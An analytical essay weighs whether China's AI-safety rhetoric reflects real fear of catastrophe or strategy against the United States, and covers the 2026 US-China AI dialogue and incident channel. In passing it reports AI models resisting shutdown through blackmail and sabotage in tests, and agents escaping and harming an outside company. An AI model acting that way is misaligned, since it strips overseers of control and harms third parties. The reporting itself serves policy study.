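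Lu doesn't claim that the concern is false. She expects safety to be one of the few subjects where American and Chinese interests may begin to overlap, which would make little sense if only one side had a real interest in it.

### Rules made where China has support

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, for terms starting on 12 February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, had called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

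Point 11 of the Action Plan asks countries to treat the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. The CSIS researchers believe the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and build soft power. Writing the rules by international consensus, as Ma proposed, would reduce American influence over them.

The vote shows that Washington was isolated, but not that Beijing was in charge. European governments presumably supported the panel for their own reasons, and independent experts may well publish findings that embarrass China. Unlike majority rule, consensus lets a determined minority hold out. Point 11 also states that governance should respect national sovereignty and differences in development. Under such rules China would risk little, since it could probably refuse or reinterpret anything it disliked. It would gain standing and some protection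 against rules made by the United States and its allies alone.

### What the slogan was for before AI

Western scholars were already treating the "shared future" slogan as a strategy in 2018, when few people linked it to AI. In *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance*, Tobin (2018) examined Xi's two UN speeches and other official statements, and concluded that the phrase sums up a plan to make the world compatible with China's political system and its rise. In Tobin's reading, partnerships centred on China would replace American alliances, and "democracy" between states would mean moving influence from the United States and its allies to China and countries that accept its ideas. Chinese leaders had long called for their country to "actively participate" in reforming global governance, but Tobin highlighted that in June 2018 Xi told officials China should help to lead it.

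*Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order* (Rolland 2018) relied more on what Chinese scholars wrote for one another. Two of them, Xu Jin and Guo Chu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the community was meant "to overcome the resistance encountered during China's rise process". In Rolland's interpretation, a story that any country can join makes it easier for China to gain power without provoking others. Her later study, *China's Vision for a New World Order* (Rolland 2020), describes the likely aim as a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony" over much of the developing world. She named developing countries and international institutions as Beijing's two priorities, six years before China founded an AI organisation whose members are mostly developing countries.

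Later evidence also suggests that the language serves competition with the United States. Chatham House (2025) found that recent Chinese commentary on the slogan clearly frames it as a counter to the United States. The chapter on the slogan moved from 60th of 61 in the Party's recommendations for the new five-year plan to 24th of 62 in the final outline. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the leadership saw an opportunity in the "deficit in global governance", and that changes in American policy probably influenced this view.

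This is good evidence that Beijing uses the slogan to compete. Most of it predates the argument over AI, so that argument can't have influenced it. But the evidence is about the slogan, and Xi left the slogan out of the 2026 speech in which he spoke most plainly about loss of control. Rolland also acknowledged that the concept had no official definition, and she had to infer the leadership's aims partly from scholars who were still debating it.

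Xu and Guo thought a community needs an "other" to unite against, and that, short of a "major threat originating from outside the Earth", only an adversary could bring humanity together. Rolland had no doubt that the adversary they meant was the United States. Xu and Guo's remark matters more now because an AI system beyond human control would be about as close to an outside threat as anything people could build. By their logic, Beijing could appeal to that danger instead of an American one, but its officials have so far mentioned both.

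### The reply from Fudan and Tsinghua

Chinese scholars reject the idea that China is using this language to campaign against the United States. On state television the day after Xi's 2026 speech, Xue Lan of Tsinghua complained that many European and American accounts portray China and the United States as direct competitors in AI. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), he said Xi had made clear that China's aim was to create opportunities for everyone. Such a statement of good intentions can't settle the matter, but other Chinese scholars have made a more substantial case.

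They begin with the fact that poorer countries are at a disadvantage. Of the 500 most powerful supercomputers listed in November 2025, 484 were in North America, Europe or Asia. The Fudan team also points to a less familiar disadvantage. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the leading models need few tokens for English. A single word in Thai or Swahili may take several, so a business working in those languages can pay several times as much for the same content. This problem is real, and cheap models that local engineers can adapt would help with it.

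The scholars then argue that countries need capacity before they can have safety, so they want to provide evaluation tools, training and shared threat intelligence to governments that lack skilled staff. Ministers from China and Southeast Asia have agreed to promote a joint AI safety network that would assess algorithms, warn of risks from models and detect deepfakes. If the network works, it will be a better answer to critics than speeches, though most of its planned work concerns existing harms.

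The argument about Washington's conduct is probably the most effective. According to this argument, China can hardly be using safety talk to outmanoeuvre a country that had already abandoned the subject. Kratsios told the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." At the Security Council he had described existential risk as an "ideological fixation". In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, the English edition of the Fudan report, Yao (2026) accuses Western countries more broadly of playing down AI safety, citing, among other evidence, the renaming of the British and American safety institutes and the shift of international summits towards investment.

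The record partly supports this. In 2023 and 2024 the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration, led a UN resolution on AI and supported a Council of Europe treaty, and it did not reject global governance outright until 2025. Beijing was already complaining about "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies in October 2023, so American withdrawal can't explain that language, although Washington's restrictions on chip exports in those years did give Beijing a real grievance. The American position has since softened a little. In June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, remained "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw value in coordinating with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

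Official commentary makes the denial of rivalry harder to accept. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a Fudan scholar's article for China Daily, praises the Action Plan as a reflection on a "Western-dominated AI governance paradigm". The Party-run Global Times used the headline *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026). A Chinese research institute, summarised in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, describes two divergent paths, one led by China and the other by the United States. But it lists six subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, beginning with extreme risks such as AI models that help people make biological weapons.

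The Fudan scholars also take loss of control seriously. They cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of scenarios when it faced shutdown, and in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of runs. They want governments to agree on red lines against intolerable risks, including the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems, which is more than Xi asked for.

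In other chapters they write as strategists. They call AI safety an important field in which great powers can display a responsible image. They say China and the United States both settle their testing methods and compliance templates at home, then promote them abroad to gain an early advantage in setting the rules. They also advise China to keep development at the centre of AI governance so that security concerns don't come to dominate it. In the terms of securitization theory, they advise against securitizing AI as a whole, though they want firm limits on its worst risks.

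### Gaining from a claim and believing it

*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, discussed whether Americans see WAICO as "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good". WAICO could be both. Governments of low-lying island states gain money and sympathy by warning about rising seas, and their warnings are true. Likewise, the fact that a claim serves Beijing's interests doesn't make it false or show that Chinese leaders disbelieve it.

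China's interest in using this language to compete with the United States makes the language weaker evidence that Beijing fears catastrophe. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that Beijing has this fear. Suppose also that a fearful government would have a 90 percent chance of speaking of humanity's fate, and an unworried one an 80 percent chance, because the language is so useful. After hearing the language, the observer should put the chance of real fear at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, which is barely higher than before.

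Now suppose Beijing delays a profitable model because it failed a safety test, and that the probability of doing this is 30 percent for a worried government and 3 percent for an unworried one. The same calculation then gives a 91 percent probability that Beijing is worried. The numbers are invented, but the point holds for any similar ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a worried government is to do something than an unworried one, and the strategic argument shows that this difference is small for general talk of humanity.

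The same reasoning limits the strategic argument. Evidence that Beijing benefits from the language makes it more likely that even an unworried government would use it, but does not show how many Chinese officials are worried. Analysts who conclude from these benefits that the concern is fake still need evidence of what officials believe.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

It helps to compare what Beijing would do under each explanation. Sincere concern means that the leaders fear a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Pure strategy means that they don't fear one but speak of it to gain an advantage. Regime security means that they fear AI mainly as a threat to the Party's power. Learning means that officials become more worried as they see for themselves what can go wrong with increasingly capable Chinese models.

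| What to look at | Sincere concern | Pure strategy | Regime security | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic texts | As grave as the diplomatic ones, or graver | Milder than the diplomatic ones | Mostly about content, hostile states and systems beyond the Party's reach | Graver as Chinese models improve |
| Timing of warnings | Follows scientific evidence from any country | Follows summits and American restrictions | Follows political scares | Follows Chinese models and Chinese accidents |
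| Costs accepted at home | Limits on the most capable models | None, unless rivals lose more | Heavy, if the Party runs the controls | Few at first, then more |
| Foreign inspection | Acceptable if it is mutual and protects secrets | Welcome only if it falls on others | Unwelcome even if it is mutual | Gradually more acceptable |
| If Washington lifted its chip controls | The warnings continue | They fade | Controls at home continue | The warnings follow the models |

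Several of the best-known facts are consistent with all four explanations. For example, Chinese officials would be expected to call for monitoring, early warning and human control under any of them, so outsiders can learn very little from such calls about which explanation is right.

Xi's July 2026 speech is similarly ambiguous. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before, as the learning explanation would predict. But China had also just founded WAICO, and the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump, as Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. A government acting strategically would want to sound concerned on both occasions.

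The domestic texts distinguish better between the explanations. Pure strategy does not easily explain the commentaries about human survival on the regulator's own website. A smaller problem for the learning explanation is that in September 2024, nearly two years before Kimi K3, TC260 described AI seizing control from humans. Some officials and advisers evidently took the danger seriously while Chinese models still lagged. Regime security explains the state security minister's essay very well, but it poorly explains a scenario in which a system copies itself and acquires resources.

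China has no binding requirement for developers to withhold a model because it has a dangerous capability. Leaders acting purely on strategy would see no need for one, and officials who are still learning may not have written one yet. Even sincerely worried leaders might hesitate to impose one for fear that the United States would race ahead. The lack of a requirement is evidence against urgent concern, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

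These explanations can also be true together. Leaders can become sincerely worried through learning, for example. Different parts of the state may also have different motives. Diplomats may want votes, engineers may worry about runaway agents, and the security services may be watching for spies. "China" may therefore have no single belief, although Xi's own view would matter most.

An American proposal that both countries slow AI development would test China's stated concern about shared risk better than any speech. A refusal would prove little, since even a government that feared AI might suspect a trick to preserve America's lead. Agreement could also be ambiguous, because China is slightly behind and could catch up during a pause that bound only the leading laboratories. The terms Beijing asked for would be better evidence than whether it accepted. A government that mainly wanted an advantage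 would try to slow the Americans more than its own companies, while one that feared a common catastrophe would also ask for limits that constrained its own developers.

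## China's answer to the 2026 slowdown call and the talks with Washington

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and urged other AI companies to slow down too. It was the closest yet to an American proposal that would test Beijing's talk of shared risks, although it came from a company and not the US government. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it two days later. But by the end of the month, Xi Jinping had told President Trump at the White House that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

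### Amodei's call and Beijing's reply

Amodei asked AI companies to slow how quickly they make their models more capable, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said they agreed. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". His essay expressed both a fear that AI would advance too fast for safety and a fear that China would advance faster than the United States.

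Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied on 14 September. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He added that the development of AI "bears on the well-being of all humanity" and asked all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development".

Guo's sentence about humanity resembles one in the 2023 Initiative, in which Beijing said that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", but he spoke of well-being, a milder word that Xi had used at APEC in 2025. The only threat Guo described was to a diplomatic process, from people who spread alarm or stir up rivalry. In Xinhua's short report, he did not mention human control or deny that AI is risky.

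The Global Times also attacked the slowdown call. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, was milder, saying that safety and advantage were becoming hard to separate. His point applies to Beijing's reply as much as to Amodei's essay, since China also had commercial reasons to prefer "open and inclusive development".

### Whether Beijing rejected the danger or the plan

One reading is that Beijing rejected the idea of a shared threat. The term "fear-mongering" criticises the fear rather than the terms of a deal. A government that worried about a common catastrophe but distrusted Amodei could have called the danger real and the remedy unfair, then named its own conditions, such as equal limits on both countries or an end to chip controls. Guo named no conditions and asked for more development.

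His reply is also a little odd if it was purely strategic, since Beijing could have welcomed a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI without giving anything up and let Chinese developers catch up. Perhaps officials expected that praising a slowdown would bring pressure on Chinese companies to slow down too, or perhaps they disliked anything that made AI look dangerous while they were promoting it abroad.

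The other reading is that Beijing rejected a plan that combined restraint with keeping the United States ahead. Someone who regards a Chinese lead as a security risk can't easily offer China equal terms, because a slowdown that let China catch up would defeat part of his purpose. Two of the three things Guo condemned, confrontation and vicious competition, concern rivalry between states. He may have been objecting to the goal of American primacy that accompanied the warning.

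American officials had given Beijing grounds for this suspicion. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks with China if it were leading the race. He wanted to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world", as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. Bessent later led the American side in the talks.

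Other governments shared some of the suspicion. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, said that countries should not use safety as a reason to deny technology to others. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) interprets this as an attack on American chip controls or on rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

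Beijing also had no partner in Washington for a slowdown. That month, Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. Accepting Amodei's argument would have meant agreeing with an American executive against the American president, without any assurance that American companies would keep their word.

The second reading explains fairly well why Beijing refused the plan, but not as well why Guo disparaged the alarm, particularly when the state security minister had published his own list of AI dangers the day before. Rao also noticed that Chinese officials were warning that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability while dismissing American calls to slow down. They evidently think fear of AI justifies stronger state control at home but not slower progress.

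Guo could easily have said that the danger was shared, but did not. That counts modestly against the idea that Beijing urgently fears a catastrophe, though a few sentences from a spokesman are weak evidence, and Xi returned to the subject of human control of AI ten days later.

Amodei proposed something closer to a common plan at the Security Council on 23 September. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," he said. According to Roytburg, he suggested beginning with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Guo's reply came nine days earlier, so it can't be taken as China's answer to this version, which would bind Americans too.

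### Talks before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding was specific but narrow, and it included no means of checking compliance.

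*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could hope to learn the same about American AI. Because a government can want talks to gather intelligence as well as to improve safety, China's willingness to attend is weak evidence of how worried it is about AI.

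In early September, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were preparing to discuss AI safety risks in the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the US side. According to Reuters, these would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term (relayed by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

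The talks took place in New York just before Xi's visit, as part of wider trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry later described the result as the countries' first dialogue on AI, which omits the earlier talks in Geneva. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

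The negotiators, Bessent and He, also bargain over tariffs, farm goods and technology controls, so either could use progress on AI safety to win trade concessions. But they have regular meetings and direct access to their presidents, which specialists in AI safety might not have.

### Xi at the White House

Trump and Xi described their aims differently on 24 September. Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He wrote that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

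Standing next to Trump later that day, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development "always under human control". Roytburg thinks this echoed speakers at the Security Council the day before, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But Chinese officials had used the phrase since 2021, so Xi didn't need to take it from them.

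The Chinese foreign ministry published a fuller account of the closed meeting, and *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes parts of it. Xi said that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and that they should not "guard against each other". He proposed that they exchange views on risks and benefits and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The remark about guarding against each other probably refers partly to chip controls, since Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests that week.

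According to the same Chinese account, Trump said, "AI concerns the future of humanity." This is very close to the wording of the 2023 Initiative and unlike anything he was posting in public. The White House had not published its own account by the following morning, so outsiders couldn't compare the two. Trump may have spoken more gravely in private, or Chinese officials may have put his remark into their standard vocabulary, as someone probably did with Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2025. Either way, Beijing wanted readers to think the American president shared its description of the problem.

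### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published the results of the visit late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its version the next day. The table uses the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The last row adds what each side said about Trump's preferred term for AI.

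| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
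| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice |

The two versions are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. It does not mean AI that surpasses human ability, which the scientists who signed the 2025 statement wanted to prohibit. Anyone who sees only the dialogue's name could easily think the two governments had agreed to discuss such systems in particular.

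The two sides did not fully agree on what to call AI either. The White House said both would use Trump's term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China's own texts kept using "AI". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that the two governments can interpret even a short joint result differently.

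Neither version of the agreed clauses contains Xi's phrase about human control. Neither mentions catastrophe, a limit on any AI system or a way to check what the other country is doing. "Risks and benefits" could cover loss of control, but also fraud, cyberattacks or the sale of AI products.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two presidents' personal relationship.

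### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit, but it is less finished than some observers' comparison to the Cold War "red telephone" suggests. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

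The summer 2026 escapes show how hard this could be. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, and that harm might well have justified a warning. Kimi K3 apparently escaped during an American firm's test, so Beijing might have learned of it from the news. If the channel covered only incidents that affect national security, as Washington first proposed, officials could argue that neither escape qualified.

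A warning can also hurt the government that sends it, because reporting a runaway system reveals a weakness in its own industry and perhaps details of a secret project. The first serious warning from Beijing would therefore be better evidence that it took the shared danger seriously than its agreement to the channel, which required almost no sacrifice. The same applies to Washington.

Chinese officials welcomed the arrangement but disclosed little about it. On 28 September Guo called AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In the same remarks, which Xinhua's Japanese service reported at greater length, he defended a central role for the UN and tied the dialogue to a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability between the two countries. He presented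 the talks as a way to spread the benefits of AI and calm relations with Washington, and did not cite fear of an accident as a reason for them.

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

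### The November round

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the talks would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

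This agenda was more substantial than the September texts. Sharing test methods could help both countries find dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public, and it doesn't require either to reveal a model's weights. But ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and said no public statement named who would staff the channel or explained what would follow a warning.

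Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a round nor the channel. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. There is no public evidence that either side has used the channel or that it is ready for use.

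In Xinhua's account, Xi devoted one sentence to AI, in a list that also covered trade, drugs, migration and online fraud. He said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to "guard against safety risks" and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi had now made the same request to Trump twice in two months, both times in general terms.

Trump, by contrast, opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC meeting that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a bilateral agreement on basic safety measures, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement. Trump could consistently reject global rules and accept a few bilateral ones, but if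 he and Xi agreed on any, they have not published them.

### Humans in military decisions

The most specific claim about the Shenzhen meeting came from Bessent the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he describes the understanding in three slightly different ways:

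- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would restrict armed forces to very different degrees. The first would require a person to take part every time a drone selected a target, while the third would let a general order an attack and leave software to choose the targets. Xinhua's account includes only Xi's broad sentence on human control and doesn't mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

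If Beijing confirmed it, this would go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and restrain China as well as the United States. It would still address only part of the scientists' fear. They worry that a capable system might escape from any laboratory, civilian or military, which a rule about launching attacks would not prevent.

| Subject | What the two sides have said | What is missing |
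|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments announced it | A published agenda, and confirmation of the November round |
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it | A definition of an incident, named staff and a procedure |
| Sharing test methods | Bessent said he expected it | Chinese confirmation and any detail |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said both presidents agreed | Chinese confirmation and a precise rule |
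| Limits on advanced AI | Neither side has promised any | Everything |

ABC News asked analysts whether more was possible. Some thought out-of-control AI would threaten both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it was. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also embraced AI as a way to compete globally. She thought this made strong joint action very difficult.

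### Chip rules and copied models

Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug, amid new friction over chips. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would be among the tests of the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

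The chip rule affects safety as well as trade. Less computing power would slow Chinese developers, so Washington is in effect restraining Chinese AI while Trump refuses to restrain American AI. A Chinese official who hears an American call for caution can reasonably ask why only China is being slowed down. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If he is right about the danger, chip controls are a safety measure, though China is unlikely to see them as a shared one.

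On the same day as the chip announcement, Mao Ning was asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, she said that AI was "the common wealth of all humanity" (全人类的共同财富) and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. That autumn, Mao and Guo both invoked all of humanity when they objected to something Americans had proposed or done, whereas Xi relied mainly on the phrase about human control when he asked Trump to cooperate on safety.

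A dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, adds to the mistrust. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July as a standard technique. The accusation makes even an exchange of test methods harder, because American companies may suspect that anything they reveal about their models will help a competitor.

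Distillation also complicates the argument for an American lead. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies depend heavily on learning from new American models. A slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would then slow their Chinese rivals too, and Amodei would have less reason to fear that China would pull ahead. If distillation matters less than Washington believes, a slowdown by American companies alone would be riskier for them, and they would have more need for reciprocal limits, which neither government has proposed.
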